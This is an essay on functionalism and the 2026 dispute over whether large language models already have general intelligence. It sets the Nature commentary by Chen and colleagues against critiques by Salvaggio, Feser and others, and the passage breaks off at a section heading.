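# Functionalism, the claim in Nature that AGI has arrived, and Eryk Salvaggio's critique

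## The dispute and the theory of mind behind it

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment by four scholars at the University of California San Diego: Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher; Mikhail Belkin, who works on machine learning; Leon Bergen, who works on linguistics and computer science; and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy. They argue that, by reasonable standards, current large language models already have general intelligence in the sense that individual people have it. Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, replied on 9 February in Tech Policy Press with *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. He traces their claim to functionalism, a theory about what mental states are, and argues that language models produce intelligent-seeming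 text without thought.

Engineers train a language model on large amounts of text. The trained model takes in some text, predicts the next piece, adds it to the text and predicts again, repeating this until it has produced a whole answer, essay or computer program. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that this task is special because predicting words well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

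Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an artificial system with cognitive abilities about as broad and deep as a human's, but there is no agreed threshold. A small group of researchers once used the term to call for their field to aim at thinking machines again. Musser notes that AGI arrived several years ago by some of the older definitions, while AI systems still lack essential faculties by others. In September 2026 the chief executive of NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI both said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man offered a definition, a test or a threshold. Chen and colleagues do define AGI, requiring both breadth, meaning abilities across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains.

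### Turing's proposal

The argument is much older than language models. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" He refused to answer it by looking at how people ordinarily use the words, since that would be like taking a Gallup poll, and proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is which. The machine tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to help the interrogator. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes, which means the machine would pass at least 30% of the time. Machines took longer than fifty years to do this. Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the *Nature* comment, mentions a San Diego experiment of March 2025 in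 which judges mistook GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.

Readers of Turing disagree about what passing his test would establish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he claimed only that a machine's ability to hold a conversation with us gives us good grounds to suppose that it has intelligence like ours. The philosopher Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, gives the test a stronger reading, as a behaviourist definition of intelligence. On his account, Turing then softened the definition, so that a machine that passes is intelligent but one that fails may be intelligent too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) sees an early form of functionalism in Turing's proposal, with thoughts as states that play certain roles in producing further internal states and verbal replies.

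### Identity theory and behaviourism

All of these theories are attempts to explain what makes a state a pain, a belief or a desire. In the 1950s the philosophers U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart proposed the identity theory, on which each type of mental state is a type of neural state. If pain in humans goes with the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres, then pain is C-fibre firing, much as water is H₂O. The theory fits well with the view that everything is physical, but it also seems to imply that a creature with a different kind of brain could not share our pains or beliefs, however closely its behaviour and internal organisation resembled ours. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block calls this fault chauvinism, by which he means denying that something has a mind when it does.

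Behaviourists had instead left what goes on inside the creature out of their account. Logical behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle held that statements about the mind mean the same as statements about dispositions to behave. "Henry has a toothache" would mean roughly that Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw. Ryle compared such dispositions to brittleness. To call a glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, not that it contains an extra item, its brittleness, that causes it to break. The approach was attractive because anyone can observe behaviour. There was therefore no puzzle about how children learn words like "pain" or how we apply them to other people, and psychologists could hope to make their field as objective as chemistry.

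Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach published the most influential objection to behaviourism in 1957. A behaviourist might define wanting an ice-cream cone as the disposition to grasp one when somebody offers it. But a person who wants a cone will grasp it only if she knows it is an ice-cream cone, and not a tube of axle grease, and has no stronger desire to lose weight or avoid owing a favour. The behaviourist can add "other things being equal", but Block (2007) points out in *What Is Functionalism?* that only references to other mental states can fill in that phrase, so the definition still needs the mental terms it was supposed to eliminate. Definitions of belief have the same problem, since a man who believes it will rain will leave his umbrella at home if he likes singing in the rain.

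In 1963 Hilary Putnam took the point further by imagining a community of perfect actors who feel pain as we do but, as a matter of regular law, have exactly the dispositions of people who feel none. They would not wince or complain in any circumstances. If such people are possible, no disposition to behave is necessary for pain. Nor is any disposition sufficient for pain if there could be perfect pretenders, who have every disposition that goes with pain but feel nothing.

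Behaviourist experimenters had a related problem. They kept rats well below normal body weight before rewarding them with food, so they were assuming, without saying so, that the rats were hungry and wanted the food. Critics concluded that a better psychology would mention such states openly.

Most philosophers regard these objections as decisive against behaviourist accounts of pain and desire. Block concedes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that they do less damage to a behaviourist account of intelligence. We can imagine someone faking pain perfectly, but it is much harder to imagine an unintelligent system faking intelligence perfectly, because keeping up the pretence would seem to require intelligence. Block answered by imagining a machine that converses sensibly by looking up stored replies.

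### Putnam's machine tables

Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, behaviour and other mental states, whatever the system is made of. Like the behaviourists, functionalists are interested in what a state does, but they also consider what happens inside the system. Distant precursors of the theory include Aristotle and Thomas Hobbes, who described reasoning as a kind of reckoning. The modern form dates from the 1960s, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some version of it is still the most widely accepted theory of what mental states are.

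Putnam modeled the first modern version of functionalism on Turing's work on computation. A machine table lists a machine's possible states and inputs and, for each combination, specifies the machine's output and next state. Block illustrates the idea with a machine that sells a drink for 10 cents and accepts nickels (5 cents) and dimes (10 cents). It needs two internal states, S1 and S2.

| Coin | Machine in S1 | Machine in S2 |
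|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | Gives nothing, goes to S2 | Gives a drink, goes to S1 |
| Dime (10 cents) | Gives a drink, stays in S1 | Gives a drink and a nickel, goes to S1 |

The machine starts in S1. If a customer puts in a dime, the machine dispenses a drink and stays in S1. If the customer puts in a nickel, the machine dispenses nothing and moves to S2, where a second nickel produces the drink. If the second coin is a dime, the customer has paid 15 cents, so the machine dispenses the drink, returns a nickel and goes back to S1. The same coin therefore has different effects depending on the machine's state.

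The table doesn't specify what S1 and S2 physically are. S1 is whatever state leads to S2 when a nickel arrives and yields a drink when a dime arrives. S2 is whatever state yields a drink on a nickel, and a drink plus change on a dime, and then leads back to S1. Each description mentions the other state, and the only terms one has to understand beforehand are those for coins, drinks and moving between states. Block suggests, as a crude picture, thinking of S1 as the desire for a dime and S2 as the desire for a nickel. No functionalist believes that a drink machine desires anything, and the serious claim is about a vastly more complicated table that would describe a creature with a mind.

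In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam proposed that pain is a state of this sort, "a functional state of a whole organism", and denied that it is a physical or chemical state of the brain. His table has sensory inputs and motor outputs in place of coins and drinks, and it gives probabilities for the moves between states because living things are less regular than vending machines. This account solves the problem that Chisholm and Geach had found. The belief that it will rain is now a state that leads to taking an umbrella when the person is also in the state of wanting to stay dry, rather than a bare disposition to take one.

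Machine tables have a drawback as a model of the mind. A machine is in exactly one of its table states at a time, and that state describes its whole condition. A person can have a headache, a belief about the weather and a wish for coffee at the same time, and each can come and go while the others stay. Most later functionalists therefore looked for another way to define mental states by their roles.

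### Lewis's method: defining mental states together

David Lewis supplied it in 1972, building on a technique of the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. The method starts from a theory of how mental states work. Block uses a deliberately tiny one: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes the person say "ouch", and worry causes the brow to wrinkle. The theory contains two mental terms, "pain" and "worry". Lewis's procedure replaces each of them with a variable and puts in front of the whole the statement that there are states which fit. With the symbol ∃ for "there is some", the result is:

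∃x₁ ∃x₂ (skin damage causes x₁, and x₁ causes both "ouch" and x₂, and x₂ causes brow wrinkling)

This is the Ramsey sentence of the theory. Everything mental has gone out of its vocabulary, and what remains is skin damage, a noise, a movement of the face and the word "causes". Pain was the term that x₁ replaced, so a definition of pain follows by adding one clause:

y is in pain if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ (skin damage causes x₁, and x₁ causes both "ouch" and x₂, and x₂ causes brow wrinkling, and y is in x₁)

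To be in pain, in other words, is to be in a state that skin damage brings about and that produces both "ouch" and a second state, which in turn wrinkles the brow. A realistic theory would have a great many mental terms, and the procedure would be the same. If T is a theory that links mental states S₁ to Sₙ with inputs I₁ to Iₖ and outputs O₁ to Oₘ, its Ramsey sentence is

∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ T(F₁ … Fₙ; I₁ … Iₖ; O₁ … Oₘ)

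and having any one of the mental states means having the state that occupies its place in this pattern.

Car parts can be defined in a similar way. A carburettor is whatever mixes petrol and air and sends the mixture to something else, which burns it. One can define the carburettor without first defining the ignition chamber, because one description of the whole engine defines both. Chisholm and Geach had shown that beliefs and desires cannot be defined without mentioning each other. Lewis's method uses this interdependence and avoids a vicious circle by defining all the terms together.

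Critics worry that a machine could meet a functionalist definition of pain and feel nothing. Block remarks that such a machine would be easy to build for the tiny theory, with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recording of "ouch" and two internal states connected in the right way. Functionalists can answer that the tiny theory is absurdly simple, and that a machine satisfying a full theory of the mind would be very different. Their hypothesis is that some theory is detailed enough for pain to be just the state that occupies pain's place in the pattern the theory describes.

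Functionalists disagree about which theory should define mental states. Lewis, Smart and David Armstrong used common sense, meaning what everybody knows about how pains, beliefs and desires behave. Jerry Fodor and Putnam looked to scientific psychology, and Block calls their version psychofunctionalism. Common sense describes inputs and outputs that anyone can observe, such as nearby objects and bodily movements, and puts few conditions on the machinery in between. A scientific theory of human thinking may describe that machinery in detail, including signals in particular neurons, so a machine that reached the same answers by a different process would fail to satisfy it. Two functionalists could therefore agree on every fact about how a language model works and still disagree about whether it has beliefs.

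Functionalism is at most a theory of the part of mental life that lies within the individual, so some mental states fall outside it. A cell-for-cell duplicate of a person, made this morning, would be functionally equivalent to that person but would not remember the person's childhood, because the duplicate never had one. Block draws the same conclusion about knowledge and other states that depend on facts outside the head.

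### Multiple realisability and the possibility of a thinking computer

If a role defines a mental state, physically different things can play that role, which philosophers call multiple realisability. A drink machine that follows the table above could be made of steel or wood, and its parts could even be scattered around the world and communicate by radio. Block's more elaborate example is the AND gate, a basic computer component that outputs a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. One can build it from switches and an electromagnet, or from a cat and three mice. In the second design, which computes the same thing as the first, the cat is on a leash attached to the third mouse's gate and strains hard enough to lift the gate only when it sees the other two mice get at their cheese.

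Putnam used the idea to argue against the identity theory, in a passage that the University of Notre Dame's *Putnam on identity theory* quotes. If the same psychological term, such as "hungry", applies to both a mammal and an octopus, but the physical state that goes with it differs between them, then hunger is not a type of brain state.

In defence of the identity theory, Jaegwon Kim pointed out that objects made of wood, metal and glass can share a temperature because their molecules have the same average kinetic energy. Different materials may therefore have a physical property in common, under the right description. Block accepts the comparison but asks what physical property all possible drink machines in state S1 share that nothing else has. Kim and Lewis also suggested separate identities for each species, so that pain is one brain state in dogs and another in people. This leaves open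 what makes both states pain, and functionalists can answer that both play the same role.

Lewis held that human pain is a brain state. In his view, "pain" means the state with a certain causal role, and in humans a neural state turns out to play that role. Putnam identified pain with the functional state and concluded that it is not a brain state. Their disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Lewis also thought that pains in different creatures have their causal role in common.

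Functionalism does not restrict minds to living tissue, so it allows for computers with mental states but does not imply that any exist. Fodor (1981), in *The Mind-Body Problem*, described for general readers the logical possibility that calculating machines could have pains. On this theory, a computer has a given mental state only if it contains states that stand in the required relations to inputs, outputs and one another. Whether a language model contains such states is a factual question about how it works inside, and the theory alone is not enough to answer it.

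Many people find even the possibility hard to accept, and Block devised a case to show why. Imagine a body that looks like yours from outside but has a hollow head with a group of little men working inside. Nerves from the sense organs light up a bank of lamps, and a set of buttons drives the muscles. A card on the wall shows the current state, say G. One man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to M if the card reads G and lamp 17 comes on. Other men handle the other entries of the table that describes you, and together they make the body react as you would. The simple version of functionalism, which identifies mental states with machine-table states, implies that the body has your mental states. Block sees reason to doubt that it has any. He accuses functionalism of attributing minds to things that lack them, which he calls liberalism, the reverse of chauvinism. Many functionalists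 accept the consequence. They say that if your best friend turned out to have such a head, you would have no reason to stop regarding him as intelligent.

### Organisation, behaviour and evidence

A behaviourist and a functionalist may reach opposite verdicts on the same well-behaved machine. Block describes two calculators that multiply decimal numbers. One converts them to binary, multiplies and converts the result back, while the other works in decimal throughout. They give the same answer to every problem, so a behaviourist will treat them as equivalent. A functionalist who cares about the steps in between will count them as different, because they run different programs. Functionalism is the more demanding theory in this respect, since a functionalist can deny that a system with faultless behaviour has a mind if the states behind the behaviour do not have the right causes and effects.

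In the 2026 dispute, Salvaggio presents functionalism as the assumption that a machine which consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. As a statement about what intelligence is, that is closer to behaviourism, because it leaves out the internal states that functionalists insist on. He uses the label loosely, but his complaint does apply to Chen and colleagues, who rely on behaviour. In a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they write that we infer other people's understanding from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and they want to use the same method for machines.

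This is a statement about evidence, not a theory of what intelligence is. Putnam kept the two apart in his own paper. He listed how we know that other people have pains and whether pains are brain states as separate questions, and discussed only the second. A doctor infers an infection from a fever without supposing that an infection is a fever. Similarly, a person may reject functionalism and still take a long record of solved problems as good evidence of intelligence. A convinced functionalist may find the same record inconclusive, because systems that work quite differently inside could have produced it. The conclusion of the comment in *Nature* therefore neither depends on functionalism nor follows from it.

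"Intelligence" in this debate means roughly the possession of thought or reason, as Block uses the word, not one person's being cleverer than another. Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be that system, is a further question. People often confuse the two; Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many who ask about AGI now really want to know whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Chen and colleagues argue that machines have general intelligence, and Salvaggio denies that they think, but neither conclusion settles whether a machine feels anything. Pain, the stock example of functionalism, can mislead here, because much of the resistance to the theory comes from the suspicion that no causal role could capture how pain feels. Reasoning may be an easier case. Block doubts functionalist accounts of pain but has no doubt that intelligence is a functional kind, more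 like a mousetrap than like water.

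## The Nature commentary's case that AI already has general intelligence

Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". As Daily Nous reports, they think any precise threshold would be arbitrary, but that we recognise clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it, however well it calculates. They don't discuss the view that nobody has general intelligence, humans included, which they consider coherent but too remote from the debate about AI.

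Their argument has six premises:

1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and clear cases fix what is sufficient. (Definition)
2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every field, likeness to humans or superintelligence. (Definition)
3. It is "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates". (Functionalism)
4. In other people, we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. (Evidence)
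5. The same inference is legitimate for machines. (Evidence)
6. Current language models behave in ways that would lead us to credit a person with general intelligence. (Evidence)

They conclude that current language models have general intelligence.

The functionalist premise is looser than Putnam's theory, which required the same internal organisation. Chen and colleagues add in the next sentence that a generally intelligent system need not copy human cognitive architecture, so by "functional" they seem to mean what a system can do rather than how its inner states cause one another. The premise mainly answers people who think that only living tissue can be intelligent. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) quotes both sentences in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* and grants that they are "not wrong", although he rejects the conclusion entirely. One can therefore accept the premise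 without being a functionalist.

### How high to set the bar

The commentary defends its standard by comparing machines with individual people. Few humans have perfect knowledge even of their own specialism, as Johnson notes in summarising the argument, and no individual can do every cognitive task. Chen says that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. The commentary also rejects the standards of industry leaders, who may ask for perfect reliability or instant learning because these would be profitable. It argues that speed and profit may result from general intelligence but do not define it.

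One contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thinks the Nature commentary lowers its standard for intelligence when convenient. The commentary does not expect a model to match number theorists at number theory and physicists at physics, because no single person could. The contributor objects that a model should do better than a person because it has far more data, memory and energy. The contributor would compare it with a human who used the same energy and space, and likens the commentary's comparison to firing a projectile from a cannon and declaring that we have achieved flight. Adjusting for resources is a reasonable way to measure efficiency but an odd way to measure intelligence, since we don't judge a mathematician's intelligence by how much energy she uses.

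Another critique, the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), objects to the label "AGI". It points out that the commentary moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use interchangeably with superintelligence. The label therefore suggests more than the commentary argues for, even though the commentary distinguishes the two. The post also doubts that human-level intelligence is a single thing. If it is many intertwined abilities, the answer to the commentary's title question is yes in one sense and no in another.

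In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus go further and accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. The term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. High scores on standard tests do not establish this ability, especially when developers train systems on the tests themselves or on similar material. Their example is a study of medical models that stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after small changes to the data. The objection also bears on Chen and colleagues' own requirement of depth, which rules out superficial engagement, because a system that fails when a problem changes slightly may not have it.

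### Three tiers of evidence

The authors do not rely on one decisive test but describe a series of increasingly demanding ones.

| Tier | What it takes | The authors' verdict in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert level | Gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
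| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and not necessary |

The experiment in which judges mistook GPT-4.5 for a human belongs to the lowest tier. For the expert tier, a contributor to Leiter Reports mentions a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The commentary does not require machines to reach the top tier, revolutionary breakthroughs, because few humans ever make one. AI systems have since settled famous open problems in mathematics, which makes that tier look closer, but the argument does not depend on their reaching it.

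Chen and colleagues add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. This is true, and reasonable, because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly also follow a story, plan a journey and notice when a question makes no sense, so we can infer a great deal about that person from one test. A machine can have one ability without the others, as a chess program does, so it has to pass many more tests before we can draw the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues partly meet this requirement by using several domains.

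### From people to machines

In an April letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to the commentary's step from people to machines, arguing that it treats humans and language models as black boxes and judges both by their outputs, when only one of them is a black box. Vannacci's longer piece in Italian, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, reconstructs the commentary's case as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain all the available evidence. The evidence here is that language models solve new mathematical problems, pass professional exams, write working code and carry skills from one field to another. If intelligence is the best explanation of such behaviour in a person, the argument goes, it should be the best explanation in a machine.

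Vannacci replies that the statistical optimisation of next-word prediction is enough to explain a language model's behaviour without mentioning intelligence. Engineers built these models and know that they work on this principle. We have no such alternative explanation for what people do, and nobody fully understands how the human mind produces thought. Vannacci argues that to establish AGI, one would have to show that the known mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does.

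This asks too much. A complete account of the brain's neurons might explain everything people do, but nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Knowing what engineers trained a model to do is also different from knowing how the model does it. Bergen, one of the commentary's authors, tells Johnson that we lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. But Vannacci is right that what we know about a machine's origins and workings is part of the evidence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar point at Daily Nous and adds that a large enough look-up table could give the right answers without any intelligence.

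### Feser's charge that a simulation would qualify

Feser thinks the argument goes wrong earlier, because the commentary never says what intelligence is. If "cognitive" tasks are the tasks that require intelligence, its definition of general intelligence is circular. The definition also lists abilities such as mathematics and language, which Feser regards as results of intelligence, much as water's clarity results from its chemical make-up. For Feser, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

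Feser's most important complaint is that the definition is too broad. If a miner defines gold as a yellow metal, his definition can't show that he has found gold, even if he has, because pyrite would pass the same test. Feser argues that a system that only simulated intelligence could likewise have all the breadth and depth that the commentary asks for. He notes that the commentary counts calculators and chess programs as "narrow" intelligences, although many critics of AI deny that these have any intelligence at all.

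None of the four authors replied under their own names in the discussion at Daily Nous, but their position suggests a reply to Feser. They could say that people identified gold by comparing it with known samples long before anyone knew its atomic structure, and that clear cases of intelligence can serve as samples too. This answers the charge of circularity but doesn't solve the problem of fakes, since pyrite also resembles the samples.

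A better answer is that simulating some things requires doing them. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet, but a program that "simulates" adding two numbers and gets the right sum has added them, and one that "simulates" proving a theorem has produced a proof. If general intelligence is a set of abilities, a system that reliably exercises them has general intelligence.

Feser could accept this and still deny that the abilities amount to thought. The reply works only if general intelligence means broad and deep ability, which makes the conclusion more modest than it sounds. Belkin, one of the commentary's authors, speaks of new kinds of minds, which suggests the stronger claim that language models think. If that is the claim, the models' abilities are only evidence for it.

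Feser thinks there is no evidence to weigh. He compares AI to the stage magic of Penn and Teller. However good their tricks are, we know they aren't doing real magic because they use sleight of hand and illusion. Computers, he says, respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings, so better programs can only produce better imitations. But neurons also respond to the physical properties of the signals that reach them, so the comparison with magic needs a separate argument that a physical process of this kind can never amount to understanding. Feser offers a fuller treatment in his book *Immortal Souls*.

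### Agency

Chen and colleagues concede that current models do not form their own goals or act unprompted. Even coding agents, which can draft features and fix bugs by themselves, typically start only when a user sets them a task. But they think autonomy matters for moral responsibility, not for intelligence. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked.

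Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, says he would ask a student for much more argument than this. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. A contributor to Leiter Reports supports this view by arguing that we call a response intelligent only in relation to some goal, and that a calculator's goals all come from its user. In an unfamiliar, open-ended situation, nobody has specified the task, so someone has to work out what is worth doing. If the user always does this, the general intelligence belongs to the user. The oracle is also a bad example, because people believed that it had divine purposes and that it chose to wait for questions.

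The argument is persuasive for open-ended situations but weaker for others. An employee who solves problems that her manager picks is still using her own intelligence. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, which critics of the commentary favour, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals, wherever those goals come from. Another contributor to Leiter Reports points out that models trained to reason step by step set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end. Researchers have also built agents that develop their own goals. Companies avoid this in their products because unpredictable goals would be a safety risk, so the contributor regards the limitation as a product choice.

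Later evidence partly supports that view. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system in unfamiliar environments without written instructions, where it must infer the goal. According to AGI Society, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Inferring a designer's hidden goal is easier than deciding what is worth doing, but it is a substantial part of what Conner asked for.

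It is also unclear what the goals, or the intelligence, would belong to. A contributor to Leiter Reports sees no natural boundary between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between two people's conversations with the same model, and suspects that marketing has taught us to see separate beings. One could reply that the commentary attributes abilities to a trained model, much as we call a chess program strong without deciding whether each game involves a new player. This reply is adequate for abilities but would be less adequate for the claim that the model has a mind.

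### Embodiment

The Nature commentary argues that requiring a body for intelligence is an anthropocentric bias that critics apply only to AI. It says we would call a brain in a vat intelligent, and also an alien that communicated with us only by radio. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent.

Daniel Story, also writing at Daily Nous, finds this hard to reconcile with the authors' definition, which refers to the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Some of these tasks involve controlling a body, so the alien could be intelligent and still lack general intelligence by that definition. The authors could reply that moving one's limbs is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows exceptions. They would then have to say how many exceptions a system may have before its intelligence is no longer general.

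Conner adds that serious critics do not require a human body, and that many people readily call some molluscs intelligent. These critics argue that general intelligence involves adapting to feedback from an environment. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* gives a developmental version of the objection, that infants learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and that their later abstract reasoning rests on these experiences. Hawking's example does not answer this version, because he grew up with a healthy body and lost the use of it as an adult. His life shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement. But infants show only how humans acquire intelligence, and a machine might acquire it in another way.

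### World models and knowledge from text

Some critics say language models lack an internal model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By this standard, a system has a world model if it can say what would happen to a glass dropped on a pillow instead of a stone floor, and can do the same in enough other cases.

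Ali Hasan objects at Daily Nous that the Nature commentary ignores John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book and produces sensible answers in Chinese. He could answer any number of counterfactual questions without knowing what they were about. The commentary in effect replaces a question about what is inside the system with one about its answers. People who ask about world models usually want to know whether the system contains a representation of, say, a room's layout and uses it to work out where things are. Correct answers are evidence of such a representation, but researchers can also look for it directly, and a contributor to Leiter Reports cites results for and against.

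The Nature commentary also rejects the complaint that models know only words. In a passage Salvaggio quotes, it calls language our most powerful tool for capturing knowledge about reality. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, replies that judges may decide a case partly on economic policy or political preference and then write an opinion that mentions only the law and the relevant facts. A model that learns from the opinions never encounters the other reasons, and legal scholars have found that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Another contributor answers that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a brilliant law student would lack the same knowledge.

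### Hallucination and slow learning

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which engineers call hallucination. Chen and colleagues say that newer models do this less, and that humans also have false memories and biases and often assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi argues at Daily Nous that the comparison depends on an ambiguous word. When a model goes wrong, it has picked the wrong statistical correlate, so it can make mistakes quite unlike a person's. But Chen and colleagues have already said that machine intelligence may differ from ours, and if it does, we should expect unusual mistakes.

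A commenter called nikolasdi raises a more serious difficulty, which is that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her answers are likely to be unreliable, while a language model's errors are unpredictable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a supporting experiment in which people and language models assessed the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, but the models tended to give confident verdicts even when told explicitly that the matter was uncertain. Knowing the limits of your knowledge is surely part of depth, so the result counts against those models, but it does not disqualify them, since plenty of intelligent people are overconfident.

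The last dispute is about learning, since children pick up a concept from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. The commentary replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good as one who took a year. Freschi considers the comparison hopeless because the gap between an infant and a language model is much larger than the gap between the two players. She thinks the simplest explanation is that the infant recognises a pattern, while the model relies on sheer quantity.

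The chess example shows that a skill is no worse for having taken a long time to acquire. But learning is itself a cognitive task that humans can do, so how well a system learns matters under the commentary's own definition. *Six misconceptions about large language models* notes that current models lack persistent online learning, meaning they do not keep learning from experience as people do. They can still adapt within a task. AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on ARC-AGI-3, so at least one trained model can work out an unfamiliar environment efficiently. Training still takes enormous resources, and models still have difficulty retaining what they have worked out once a task is over.

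## Salvaggio's case that language models work without thought

Salvaggio accepts much of what Chen and colleagues say about the abilities of language models. In his essay of 9 February, he writes that the models certainly do things, and that he can deny that they think without calling them useless. He objects to calling what they do "intelligence", because he thinks the word suggests that a humanlike process produced the results, when a different process did.

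Salvaggio comes to the subject from art and media studies. A profile by metaLAB, a Harvard research group, *Eryk Salvaggio*, describes his work as a mixture of digital art, hacking, policy research and media theory. He says in *A Critical Vocabulary FOR Artificial Intelligence*, a glossary on his website Cybernetic Forests, that he was already working with language models in 2019, when he wrote about how people might respond to text from OpenAI's GPT-2. His main interest is still what readers do with machine-made text.

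### Intelligence as discernment

Salvaggio admits that intelligence is hard to define, but tentatively describes it as an inner state that makes discernment possible, with an impulse to produce and resolve doubt. Someone in this state can weigh evidence, experience and cues from her surroundings as the world changes. For example, a doctor whose patient seems to have flu might doubt that diagnosis when the fever keeps coming back, and order a blood test to settle the matter. By this definition, she shows intelligence by doubting the diagnosis and resolving her doubt, while a colleague who read the right diagnosis off a card would show none.

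Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by strong performance in many domains, so they and Salvaggio could agree on how well a model performs every task and still disagree on whether it is intelligent. Yet Salvaggio's definition is more compatible with functionalism than his essay suggests. He describes the inner state largely by its function, which is to respond to evidence, give rise to doubt and lead to a judgement. A functionalist could accept this and ask whether a language model contains such a state. The definition alone therefore can't show that models lack intelligence, and Salvaggio says readers may prefer a different one. He also needs an account of how the models work.

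### A test that became a design goal

Sensible text has long been a good sign of thought, because thoughtful people write it. Salvaggio's central argument is that this sign may fail for language models, which engineers built from enormous amounts of such text to produce more of it. A model might write sensibly whether or not it thinks, and if so, its writing isn't evidence either way. Salvaggio says that the AI industry has turned a philosophical inquiry into a "design brief", and he calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it.

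Salvaggio speaks of an inverted relationship between intelligence and its "indicator lights". The oil light on a dashboard is useful because a sensor in the engine controls it. If a mechanic wires the light straight to the battery, it will look the same whether or not the oil is low. The driver can no longer rely on the light, but she can't conclude that the oil is low. Similarly, if the charge of circularity succeeds, it shows that language models' fluent text is poor evidence of thought, but not that the models lack thought.

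Salvaggio recognises that Turing's machine was also supposed to trick its judges, so he doesn't object to design as such. But he overstates his case when he says that engineers design language models for the explicit task of deceiving functionalists, since most engineers have probably never thought about functionalists. His argument doesn't require an intent to deceive, because a model that fits human writing closely enough will produce text that resembles it anyway. The argument applies most clearly to conversation, where sounding thoughtful was part of the goal.

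### Behaving as if

Salvaggio recommends describing how a model behaves without inferring that it thinks. He would say that a model that passes the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, behaves as if it knows the law, where some people would say that it knows the law. He would describe a machine that passes the Turing test in the same way, and he points out that image generators, which are far simpler than language models, fool people every day.

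Taken literally, this as-if description could also fit a model that does know the law, because a good lawyer also behaves as if she knows it. It describes the behaviour but not its cause. Salvaggio adds that current systems don't even behave as if they know the law in some respects that matter in practice, such as valuing truth. This criticism of their performance would apply less to a model that stopped inventing cases, but the as-if description would still fit a model that never made a mistake.

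Salvaggio concedes that the distinction hardly matters for some tasks. Code either runs or it doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell apart from one that can, and human programmers make mistakes too. He contrasts this with a study of police brutality, and asks how "functional" a model must be to behave as if it had felt a baton in its back. The words in such a study have to convey something that happened to somebody.

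It is less clear whether language models work as a source of consolation. A lonely user may feel better after talking to one, but Salvaggio thinks the comforting presence is the user's own projection and the user may be growing more isolated. A therapist might say the system doesn't work while the user insists that it does, and calling the model intelligent would not help settle their disagreement.

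### The prompt and the reader

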